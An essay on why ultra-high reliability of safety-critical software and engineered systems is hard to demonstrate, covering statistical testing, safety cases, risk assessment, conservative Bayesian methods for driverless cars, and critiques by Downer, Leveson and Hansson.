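Hardware engineers get high reliability from mediocre parts by using several of them, on the assumption that separate parts rarely break at once. The software equivalent is to have three teams each write a program from the same specification, then use the majority answer.

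Suppose each of the three versions gives a wrong answer to one input in a million, so that p = 10^(−6). If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3p², or 3 × 10^(−12). At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Testers could confirm the failure rate of each version in about five weeks, so if the failures were independent, a feasible test would demonstrate ultra-high reliability. But if all three versions failed on the same inputs, the system would fail about once in 280 hours.

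John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99 per cent confidence.

Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, but Littlewood argues that versions would tend to fail together even if programmers did not, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 7 per cent of those and on no others. Each version then fails on 0.07 per cent of all inputs, as in the experiment, but any two versions fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

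Redundancy still helps. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites a later analysis of the Knight and Leveson data, in which three voting versions were five to nine times as reliable as a single one, but the calculation above requires a factor of many thousands. Measuring the actual gain is also as hard as the original problem, because the system fails whenever two versions fail together, so joint failures must be as rare as the failure target for the whole system requires.

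Butler and Finelli show how easily a tester could wrongly conclude that versions of a program fail independently. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would then have a better than 90 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. A tester who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. Experiments on less reliable programs can refute independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but no feasible experiment can confirm it for programs as reliable as high-stakes systems require.

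### Slow systems and fast computers

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. The average time to the first failure in a test is

D = RKt / P,

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour in service, t is the length of the mission in hours and P is the permitted probability of failure. A flight control program handles about ten inputs a second or more, so K is huge. A program that receives one input a day does so little that, at a tenth of a second per test, testers can run through a year of its work in under a minute. For a 10-hour mission and a target of one in a billion, D falls to 32 years for a program with one input an hour, 1.3 years for one input a day and 16 days for one input a month.

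They did not expect much from this exception, because slow systems usually do more computing for each input and testers also have to check every answer. The exception does help explain why the Sizewell test was feasible, since a reactor needs its protection software so rarely that 46,000 demands represent thousands of years of service.

Cheaper computing has since weakened the statistical argument about fast systems too. A million processors, each running a copy of the flight control program, could accumulate ten billion hours in about 14 months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their own paper after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible. But they argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation and the software that checks the answers are trustworthy. To confirm Butler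 and Finelli's target, the checking software would have to judge about 10^15 answers, and it would miss every instance of any kind of mistake it could not recognise.

Littlewood and Strigini still stand by their 1993 conclusion that nobody has a way to confirm ultra-high reliability when a system depends on complex software. They never set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though other writers often say they did, and they call it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. Requirements have meanwhile become stricter. The whole protection system at Sizewell B, including the hard-wired backup to its software, had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. For a later British reactor design, the EPR, the figure was one in a billion. Where nobody can demonstrate such a figure in advance, they suggested in 1993 setting a weaker requirement for some systems,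 at least at first, and openly treating the choice as a political decision about acceptable risk. This seems more honest than certifying a figure nobody has demonstrated.

### Trans-science

Nuclear engineers faced the same difficulty twenty years before Butler and Finelli. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), coined the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples is the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident, which calculations at the time put at perhaps one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking this directly would mean building 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years, and even then the expected number of accidents would be one.

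He also gives the example of radiation. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems should raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Detecting an increase that small with 95 per cent confidence would take about eight billion mice.

Weinberg applied the term "trans-science" to questions that would cost too much to answer, questions about human behaviour, which he thought too variable to predict precisely, and questions about values. A letter in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. The objection is fair and applies to the statistical argument about software, where cheaper computing has made some tests once called impossible feasible.

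Engineers can also avoid the need for an answer by changing the system. American rules had allowed reactors to expose groups of people living nearby to an average of 170 millirems a year, and scientists argued bitterly about whether this was harmful. Engineers then learned to build reactors that kept exposure to a hundredth of that or less. Weinberg thought this brought exposure much closer to a level that all scientists could agree posed no danger.

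He also doubted the calculated accident rate because it covers only the failures that analysts have thought to list, and they have no proof that the list is complete. For example, all experts agreed that, without further precautions, a boiling water reactor would suffer a catastrophe if every safety rod failed just as the turbine tripped. They disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail at once.

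### Tests rest on theories

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, extends this doubt from calculations to tests. Any number of factors might affect how a system behaves in use, but a tester can reproduce only a few. He therefore argues in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019) that every test relies on a theory about which factors matter. Another test could check that theory, but that test would rely on a theory too.

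One of his examples is a bacterium that a German company modified in the 1990s to turn plant waste into alcohol. The first American safety tests reportedly used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon put the bacterium into living soil, the wheat growing in it died within two weeks because the bacterium had interacted with other organisms there. Repeating the sterile test, even a million times, would not have revealed this problem. Scientists still dispute how close the company came to releasing the bacterium.

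Software testers face the same difficulty. Ladkin and Littlewood, who defend statistical testing, insist that it is valid only if the inputs in future use have exactly the same distribution as those in the test. They describe a program whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Without the jammer, a long test would have led to a false conclusion despite its impressive record.

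Daniels and Tudor go further and doubt that the statistics suit most software at all. A program that cannot handle 29 February could run from 1 March 2016 to the end of 28 February 2020, or 35,040 hours, and fail the next day. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour differs from running one copy for a million hours, since a fault that takes two hours to develop will never appear in the short runs. This is a serious problem for the plan to save time by using a million processors. Testers can reduce it by simulating different dates and running some copies for longer, but only if they have realised that dates and running times might matter.

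*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the term "epistemic accident" for an accident that happens because engineers held a false belief about a technology, but had good reasons for it. In the "normal accidents" described by the sociologist Charles Perrow, small and familiar faults combine in a way that nobody could have predicted. Normal accidents are unlikely to happen twice in the same way, whereas an epistemic accident is likely to recur until someone finds the false belief. In 1954, for example, two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months because metal fatigue had started at the corners of their square windows.

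Downer argues that epistemic accidents must exist, because some accidents result from false beliefs and even the best-founded beliefs may be false. This does not quite follow, since the false beliefs behind real accidents might all have been careless. So he needs at least one convincing case, and the one he examines most closely is Aloha Airlines Flight 243.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 flying from Hilo to Honolulu lost about 18 feet of the upper part of its cabin at 24,000 feet. The pilots landed on Maui. One of the 95 people on board, a flight attendant, died, and eight others suffered serious injuries.

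Boeing had designed the fuselage to survive a tear. Strips of metal called tear straps divided the skin into panels 10 inches square, so that a crack would turn at a strap and a single panel would flap open, releasing the air pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Boeing's engineers expected the largest holes to come from broken engine blades, so they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as intended. To test for metal fatigue, they pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many times as they expected in an aircraft's working life, and found no major cracks.

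Boeing had tested a new, well-bonded fuselage section in a dry laboratory. The aircraft in Hawaii was 19 years old, the glue between its metal sheets had bonded badly, and it flew in warm, salty air. Salt water got between the sheets and corroded them, which put extra stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed at many neighbouring rivet holes, then suddenly joined into one that was too long for the tear straps to stop. Running the test for more pressure cycles would have made its result more precise, but the result still would not have applied to this aircraft.

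The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) instead gave the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage. It also criticised the airline's management and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had not required all the joint inspections that Boeing had proposed. The board's vote was four to one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*.

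The history of warnings also counts against Downer's reading. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, Boeing told airlines to inspect the joints for corrosion in 1972 and for fatigue cracks in 1974. Reports of tear straps coming unglued began the same year. By 1987 cracks had appeared on aircraft in service, and Boeing raised its bulletin to alert status.

Downer replies that engineers knew about the cracks but believed they grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, and that the signs look like warnings only in hindsight. This is plausible for the early reports but much less so for an alert bulletin in the year before the accident. The belief in the tear straps seems to have been well founded when Boeing designed the aircraft but doubtful by 1988. The case therefore shows that a design can pass a careful test because both rest on the same false assumption. Better inspections would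 probably have prevented the accident, so the case does not show that it was unavoidable. Downer accepts that people can contest any particular example.

### How much the arguments prove

The statistical argument is stronger for stricter safety targets. The American target for road deaths, about 3.5 per ten million hours of driving, is just outside the range of ultra-high reliability. A large fleet can accumulate enough hours to test a claim at that level, but Waymo's did so while already carrying the public. No ordinary test programme before use comes close to the hours needed for a target a hundred or a thousand times stricter.

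The argument also concerns only what people can demonstrate, and a system may be far more reliable than anyone can show in advance. Littlewood notes that recent airliners have borne out the claims engineers made for them before they entered service. But Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, doubts that other industries can easily copy the practices behind that success.

Downer's argument about knowledge applies to any safety target, because a test lasting a hundred hours can leave out an important condition just as easily as one lasting a billion. But Downer does not estimate how likely it is that testers have overlooked something, or how much harm would follow. Downer offers only the rough guide that epistemic accidents are more likely in highly innovative systems, where engineers have less experience to correct their beliefs.

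Critics can reply that no empirical claim is fully testable. Weinberg himself observed that no finite experiment can prove anything completely harmless, yet people still rely on tests of medicines and bridges. The objection applies equally to these, so it gives no reason to distrust reactors in particular. This reply is correct but limited, and Downer concedes that engineers can greatly reduce accidents even if they can never eliminate them. Littlewood and Strigini sensibly conclude that engineers should state how confident they are in a claim, since they can never be certain of it.

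The reply does not rescue the most extreme claims, though, because the same amount of doubt does more damage to a stricter claim. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, while the other 10 per cent have one in 100. Someone who boards a new model without knowing which group it belongs to faces a risk of up to

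0.9 × 10^(−7) + 0.1 × 10^(−2) ≈ 10^(−3),

or about one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the certified figure. If the certified figure had been one in 1,000, the same doubt would only have doubled it, to 1.9 in 1,000. The 10 per cent is an illustration and surely far too high for real airliners, but even if only one new model in 10,000 were that bad, the risk would still be about ten times the certified figure.

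## The view that safety must be argued from design and evidence together

Before a system is tested, its engineers already know what its parts are, how similar parts have failed in other machines, and what they did to make a failure harmless. A tester who judges a new reactor only by how long it has run without an accident ignores this knowledge, and will never collect enough hours to confirm ultra-high reliability. Many safety engineers conclude that the remaining confidence has to come from the design and from an understanding of how it can fail.

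The fail-safe railway signal is a simple example. In older ones, a wire holds the arm at "clear", and a weight pulls it to "stop" if the wire snaps. An inspector can trust this design without watching a million wires snap, because gravity will not fail. The inspector must still check that the weight is heavy enough and that rust or ice cannot hold the arm in place, but ordinary tests can settle both points. Knowing the design lets the inspector rely on these easy tests instead of trying to answer a question that no feasible test could settle.

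Aviation authorities reason in a similar way about far more complicated machines. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini point out in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that the authorities' rules let a manufacturer support its claims about a complex system by designing and checking it thoroughly, instead of with statistics. Littlewood observed that recent airliners have borne out such claims, and this is probably the best evidence that the approach can work.

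### A safety case for an insulin pump

A safety case sets out this kind of reasoning in writing so others can examine it. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the idea to a series of British disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. He uses an insulin pump to illustrate a safety case.

The main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", which the engineers must first define. The claim covers one model of pump, used as its guide describes, and "adequately safe" means that they have made the risk from every hazard as low as reasonably practicable. They list three hazards, which are that the patient's blood sugar may fall too low, that it may rise too high, and that the pump may cause an infection. For each hazard, the engineers make a sub-claim that they have dealt with it, and they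 divide these sub-claims further until evidence can support each statement directly.

Suppose that the evidence on low blood sugar is a laboratory test in which the pump never delivered more than 0.02 millilitres an hour, whatever buttons the testers pressed. Standard insulin contains 100 units per millilitre, so the patient can receive at most 2 units an hour, and suppose that this is safe for everyone who will use the pump. This argument assumes that the pump contains standard insulin, but manufacturers also sell insulin five times as strong. A patient who filled the pump with that could receive 10 units an hour, even if the pump worked perfectly. Repeating the test would not reveal the problem, because the test result is correct. The engineers would find it only by asking what else has to be true for the result to support the claim.

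Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge to such an argument. A hospital record of an overdose during routine use would be evidence that the claim is false. The discovery about strong insulin removes the reason for believing the claim, without proving it false. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call both kinds of challenge "defeaters" and recommend that engineers write them into the safety case together with the answers. Here a good answer would be to change the design, for example by fitting a connector that accepts only cartridges of standard insulin.

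In *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017), Rushby says that engineers making a safety argument should consider everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change their conclusion. This is a useful ideal, but engineers cannot know when they have reached it. Some researchers want to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves, but NASA (2016) found that the proposed methods lack supporting evidence and can give implausible results.

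### Calculating the chance of an accident

Much of the evidence about a reactor's safety comes from calculation. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the events that could start an accident, follow each one through the safety systems that should stop it, and estimate how often each system would fail.

Take an invented reactor that loses power from the grid once in ten years. Its diesel generator then fails to start one time in 100. If the generator does start, the chance of core damage is one in 100,000. If it does not, a battery-driven pump has to cool the core, and the pump fails one time in 100. The calculation has one branch for each case:

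core damage per reactor-year = 0.1 × [(0.99 × 0.00001) + (0.01 × 0.01)] ≈ 0.000011,

or about one in 91,000.

Confirming this figure directly would take 273,000 reactor-years without core damage, by the rule of 3. But most of the inputs are easy to check. The grid operator has records of power cuts, and 300 starts without a failure would confirm the figure for the generator. The exception is the one in 100,000, which would have to come from a further calculation of the same kind. Analysts can therefore calculate a very low figure for the whole reactor from much higher figures for its parts.

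The calculation also helps engineers decide what to improve. The second branch accounts for 91 per cent of the risk, so a better pump would reduce the risk far more than any change to the first branch. This conclusion would probably hold even if moderate errors in the inputs made the total inaccurate.

The weak point is the multiplication of 0.01 by 0.01, which is correct only if the generator and the pump fail independently. Suppose that one generator failure in ten is caused by a flood that also disables the pump. The pump then fails in about 11 per cent of the cases where the reactor needs it, instead of 1 per cent, and the chance of core damage rises tenfold, to about one in 9,100 per reactor-year. Every test of the generator and the pump could still give the same results as before. Knight and Leveson found the same problem with multiple versions of a program, and it is just as hard to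 rule out by testing here.

An outsider may find it hard to tell whether the analysts have made such a mistake. In *NYTimes*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) recalls a European regulator who told her he could not do his job without probabilistic risk assessment, because the systems had become too complex for his staff to understand in detail. She asked how they could then know whether the results were even reasonable, and he had no answer.

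### Combining prior confidence with failure-free miles

Once a system is in use, its operating record should add to the engineers' initial confidence. Bayes' theorem can combine the two, but it requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Engineers rarely have one. They might be able to defend 90 per cent confidence that the rate is below some figure, but not a whole distribution. If they fill in the rest with a convenient formula, and the system then has few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the formula they chose.

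Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only the statement the engineers can defend. It reports the result for the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

Suppose that the engineers of a driverless car are 90 per cent confident, before any road test, that it will cause at most one death per billion miles. The regulator requires at most one per 100 million and wants to be 95 per cent confident of it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that, when testing produces no deaths, the least favourable prior consistent with the engineers' statement has only two points. It places 90 per cent of the probability at exactly one death per billion miles, the worst rate the statement allows, and the other 10 per cent just above one per 100 million. The 10 per cent sits there because a much more dangerous car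 would soon have an accident in testing, whereas a car that only just fails the requirement is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

The chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−εn) for the good car and e^(−pn) for the bad one. After n such miles, Bayes' theorem gives

confidence = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Setting this equal to the required confidence c and solving for n gives

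n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

With the figures above, the logarithm is ln(19/9), or 0.747, and p − ε is 9 × 10^(−9), so the car needs 83 million miles without a death. The rule of 3, which uses no prior, requires 300 million. The formula also reproduces the result of Zhao and colleagues, who used the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the bound and set a goal a hundred times lower. Their calculation required 69 million miles, compared with 275 million under the RAND Corporation's method.

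The saving depends on the prior confidence, as the same formula shows.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the bound |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 80% | 173 million |
| 50% | 327 million |
| 10% | 571 million |

If the engineers are less than about 56 per cent confident beforehand that the car is acceptable, the Bayesian method requires more miles than the rule of 3. If they are 95 per cent confident, it requires none, because their opinion alone satisfies the regulator. The phrase "95 per cent confidence" also means different things in the two methods. In the rule of 3, it means that an unacceptable car would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a good record. In the Bayesian method, it is the probability that the car is acceptable. So the 83 million miles do not provide quite the same assurance as the 300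 million, although a regulator might reasonably act on either.

No amount of driving will support a claim stricter than the engineers' own goal, because a car that meets the goal might have a rate of exactly one in a billion, and the engineers' statement gives no reason to expect better.

The hardest part is justifying the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, checked with similar care, turned out to be as good as their makers believed, or relying on a simple backup that can bring the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The second seems more promising for driverless cars, because the first needs evidence from earlier cars. Confirming by the rule of 3 that even one earlier car had met a goal of one death in a billion miles would take three billion miles without a death, and Waymo has driven less than a tenth of that.

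### Accidents, updates and missing details

The result above applies only to a record with no deaths. To handle deaths, Zhao and colleagues add a floor, the lowest death rate that any car could achieve given that tyres burst and engines fail, and set it at one death in 10^15 miles. With that floor, a single death raises the requirement in the example from 83 million miles to about 1.7 billion. By comparison, a single death would turn the rule of 3 into a rule of 4.7 and raise its requirement only from 300 million miles to 474 million.

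This happens because the least favourable prior changes after a death. It now places the good car at the floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not the good one. Few engineers would believe a car could be that safe. If they could justify a floor of one in ten billion miles, the requirement would drop to about 540 million miles. A cautious method can therefore be very sensitive to an assumption that nobody cares much about. Waymo has at least two fatal crashes on record, so it would already need this less favourable version of the calculation.

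Cars and the places where they drive also change. Zhao and colleagues consider a company whose car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers there. The company now wants to move to another city. If it is certain that the car will be no less safe there, it needs no further testing. If it is 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if it is 80 per cent sure, about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice the original 69 million because the engineers' confidence in their goal applied directly only to the first city. The same figures apply to a new version of the software in the same city.

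Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the least favourable prior depends on the evidence and on the exact claim, so a prior that is cautious for one purpose may be reckless for another. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who reuses a prior from a different question will always err towards optimism.

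Missing details in the operating data can do similar damage. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor in a driverless car. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a danger, and a log may record a failure without recording which type it was. The missing detail makes no difference until the first failure, after which it can matter enormously. In one of their examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. To regain 95 per cent confidence, an assessor who takes the type of mistake into account needs about ten trillion further correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as one who ignores it.

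In another version, no number is enough, because the assessor has set a floor for mistakes in general but not for each type. Under the least favourable prior, a good monitor can then be one that never raises a false alarm, so a single false alarm proves that the monitor is not good. When logs are incomplete, Salako and Muhammad advise working out the result for every possible mix of mistakes and using the worst.

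Their results also assume that the conditions of use stay the same and that each decision is independent of the last. If mistakes come in clusters, even a record without mistakes can mislead, because a long run of easy conditions might explain it. When they allowed for some doubt about independence, confidence rose at first as correct decisions accumulated, but later fell towards zero. They therefore limit their results to the periods between major software updates or changes in the surroundings. These periods may be short for a growing fleet of driverless cars.

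### The chance that the analysis is wrong

All these methods give the risk on the condition that the analysis is sound. Strigini's sum for new airliners is one instance of a general rule that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) set out in *Probing the Improbable*:

P(accident) = P(accident if sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose that analysts calculate a risk of one in a billion, that there is a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in their analysis, and that the risk would be one in 100,000 if it were flawed. The total is

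(10^(−9) × 0.999) + (10^(−5) × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10^(−8),

or 11 in a billion. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw. More work on the original calculation would barely help: if the analysts brought their figure down to one in a trillion, the total would still be ten in a billion.

Ord and colleagues argue that serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. They cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. A flaw can lie in the background theory, in the model that applies it to the case, or in the arithmetic. Even the arithmetic is less reliable than one might hope. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, and about 11 per cent of the statistical results checked in *Nature* and *British Medical Journal* papers contained errors. An error rate below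 one in a billion is not credible for any human activity, although safety analysts may well be more careful than this and many of these errors would not change a conclusion.

When the calculated risk is one in a billion, correcting a flaw will nearly always raise it, because there is almost no room for it to fall. If the calculated risk were 30 per cent, a flaw might just as easily mean that the true risk is lower.

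A more serious difficulty is that someone has to guess the risk in the case where the analysis is flawed. In their own example, Ord and colleagues put this risk at one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000, which raises the total to just over one in a million, almost a hundred times the figure above. The formula therefore does not measure risk, but it does show that once the estimated risk falls below a certain point, analysts should stop refining the calculation and start looking for mistakes in it.

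A second, independent argument for safety can greatly reduce the estimated risk. If it also had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both arguments would be flawed only one time in a million, and the total in the first example would fall from 11 in a billion to almost exactly one in a billion. But arguments about the same machine often share assumptions, so one flaw can affect both. If one flaw in ten did, the total would still fall to about two in a billion.

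Operating experience also reduces the doubt, though slowly. Bishop and colleagues imagine assessors who are 80 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 missions. Under the least favourable assumption about the other 20 per cent, the assessors would need about 1,000 missions without an accident before they could put the risk of an accident on the next mission at one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues recommend introducing new systems in small numbers at first, so that few people are exposed while the doubt is greatest.

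### Arguments that look for confirmation

The chance of a hidden flaw depends on how hard people have looked for one. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, which had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000.

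Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of the Nimrod in the UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and found the safety case almost worthless. Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the aircraft's manufacturers wrote it without help from the people who flew and maintained the fleet. They left 40 per cent of the risks unresolved, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. According to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, nobody was alarmed because those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since it had flown successfully for 30 years. The operating record and the study of the design should have served as checks on each other, but people trusted the record so much that they neglected the design.

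Leveson thinks the method itself encourages this. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias), and those who write a safety case start from the claim that the system is safe. She adds that reviewers have the same bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias.

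The bias would also undermine conservative Bayesian inference, which protects against a badly shaped prior but not against an overconfident one. If engineers claim 90 per cent confidence when only 50 per cent is justified, they will stop driving after 83 million miles when they should have driven 327 million.

Leveson prefers detailed rules based on past accidents, and points out that civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, relies on such rules and not on safety cases. This is a fair objection to safety cases, but not to the broader view, since the aviation rules also require engineers to study the design and its possible failures. The rules mainly stop the manufacturer from choosing its own argument. But a company may become complacent, believing it is safe because it has followed the rules, and rules are less useful for a new technology with few past accidents.

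Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, which he calls invaluable when people use them properly. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would set out to manage risks instead of assuming safety. He also proposed giving crews and maintenance staff a major part in the writing. Under the procedure Hawkins proposes, writers must look for reasons the argument might be wrong each time they add a layer to it, and independent reviewers later examine the whole argument. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case to try to prove the system unsafe, and they invited outside experts to attack their own draft arguments.

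These are sensible answers to the charge of bias, and a reviewer whose job is to find a fatal flaw seems much more likely to question 30 years of good luck. But there is little evidence on how well they work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) are researchers at a university that did much to develop safety cases, yet they concede in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the value of safety cases in general is poor.

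The accident figures do not settle the matter either. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replied that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore rules, so he is not neutral, but he is right that major accidents are too rare and have too many causes for a simple comparison to show much.

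Wilkinson's answer to confirmation bias is a strong regulator that challenges every safety case, which requires many skilled people. By Leveson's count, Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. If the United States adopted safety cases without hiring many more inspectors, companies would produce the documents, but hardly anyone would have time to challenge them.

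## The view that safety is not a single quantity

Crash counts and probabilistic risk assessments each produce a single figure, such as crashes per million miles or core damage events per reactor-year. Some philosophers, engineers and social scientists doubt that any such figure can represent safety as a whole. Their reasons differ, and some of their arguments are much better than others.

### What a low probability leaves out

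The Titanic had sixteen watertight compartments, and four of them could flood without danger. People therefore believed the ship unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for a ship that really is unsinkable. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. The same money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong.

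Decision theorists distinguish between choices where people know the probabilities, as at a roulette table, and choices under uncertainty, where they know them poorly or not at all. Hansson argues that engineers have always protected people against dangers of both kinds. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the heaviest load its designers expect. The extra strength allows for heavier loads and weaker materials than expected, for which the designers may have statistics, but also for errors in their theory and kinds of failure nobody has thought of. Sweden's plan for nuclear waste puts it in copper canisters, surrounds these with clay and buries them in deep rock. By the usual standards of probabilistic risk assessment, the waste would not need all three barriers. A repository without the clay might have almost the same calculated risk, but on Hansson's view it would be less safe.

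Hansson, Niklas Möller and Martin Peterson have proposed a definition of safety that includes the severity of the harm, its probability, and the uncertainty about both. They conclude that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable and settle for an intersubjective one, which relies on judgements that different people can share.

One could reply that doubt about a calculation is just another probability and belongs in the sum, as Ord and colleagues proposed. Suppose that the lifeboats cost ten million dollars, that they would save 1,000 people if the ship sank, and that the calculated chance of its ever sinking is one in 100,000. The cost per life saved is then

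10,000,000 / (1,000 × 0.00001) = 1 billion dollars.

Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that the calculation is badly wrong, in which case the ship has a one in 100 chance of sinking. The overall chance rises to about one in 1,000, and the cost per life falls to about ten million dollars. The lifeboats may then be worth buying, and we can show this using only probabilities and deaths.

Hansson doubts that a calculation can correct accurately for the possibility that it is itself wrong, and the estimates of one in ten and one in 100 are guesses. Engineers who include such guesses should therefore report them separately from the calculated figure.

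Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering* attributes many misunderstandings between experts and the public to an ambiguity in the word "safe". A machine is safe in the absolute sense if it is certain not to cause harm, and in the relative sense if it is unlikely to. An engineer who calls a reactor safe normally means the relative sense, but residents who understood the absolute one will feel deceived after any accident. *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2015) found that ordinary usage is less absolute than this suggests, since people frequently use comparative forms such as "safer". It also found that "risk" rarely has a numerical meaning in everyday language, so a company that answers "Is it safe?" with a rate may not be answering the person's question. The ambiguity is a good reason for engineers to say which sense they mean, but not to stop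 measuring, since relative safety comes in degrees.

### A property of the whole system

Leveson has a different objection to single figures, at least when engineers calculate them from figures for the parts. She regards safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how the parts of a system interact. A hospital laboratory may analyse a blood sample correctly, and the doctor may act sensibly on the information available, yet the patient may be harmed because the result never reached the doctor. Improving one part can also make another worse. For example, a hospital that shortens the queue in its emergency department may strain the departments that take the patients next.

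She therefore treats safety as a matter of control. The people with a stake in the system decide which losses are unacceptable, and engineers identify the hazards that could lead to them. They then design the whole system, including its management, to eliminate or limit those hazards. For example, hospital staff sometimes connect a tube carrying liquid food, medication or oxygen to the wrong line. Rules and training make this mistake rarer, but connectors that do not fit each other prevent it. The second solution is safer however likely a wrong connection is, although it costs more than using the same connector everywhere.

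Safety may be measurable even if, as Leveson argues, it is a property of the whole system rather than of its parts. A gauge can measure the pressure of a gas, although no single molecule has a pressure. Similarly, a hospital's overall death rate includes deaths caused by bad communication between departments. Leveson's argument is a much stronger objection to calculations that combine the failure rates of parts, because these can miss accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which every part worked as specified.

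Her approach also suggests measuring whether the assumptions that engineers made during design still hold, and she wants operators to keep checking them. If the designers of a hospital alarm assumed that a nurse would respond within two minutes, an auditor can time the nurses. This can reveal a problem before a patient dies, but only if somebody wrote the assumption down.

### Counting what goes right

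The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel objects to accident counts because they give little information about normal work. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) point out in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* that the safer a system becomes, the less there is to count. A perfectly safe hospital would have no accidents to measure, and its managers would struggle to show that their spending on safety had achieved anything. The paper calls the usual aim, that as few things as possible go wrong, "Safety-I". Under its alternative, "Safety-II", safety is the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right.

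One argument for this view rests on the difference between work as managers imagine it and work as people do it. A guideline on a common complaint such as asthma can run to fifty pages or more, and some public health systems have over 2,000 policies technically in force. Doctors who followed all of them exactly would have little time left for patients. Staff therefore adjust what they do to the time, equipment and information they have. These adjustments usually produce good results and occasionally contribute to harm.

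Accident counts do not measure how well a system could cope with unusual strain. Suppose two hospitals harm the same number of patients in a year, but one has spare beds and rested staff, while the other gets through each week by improvising. The second is much more likely to fail in an epidemic.

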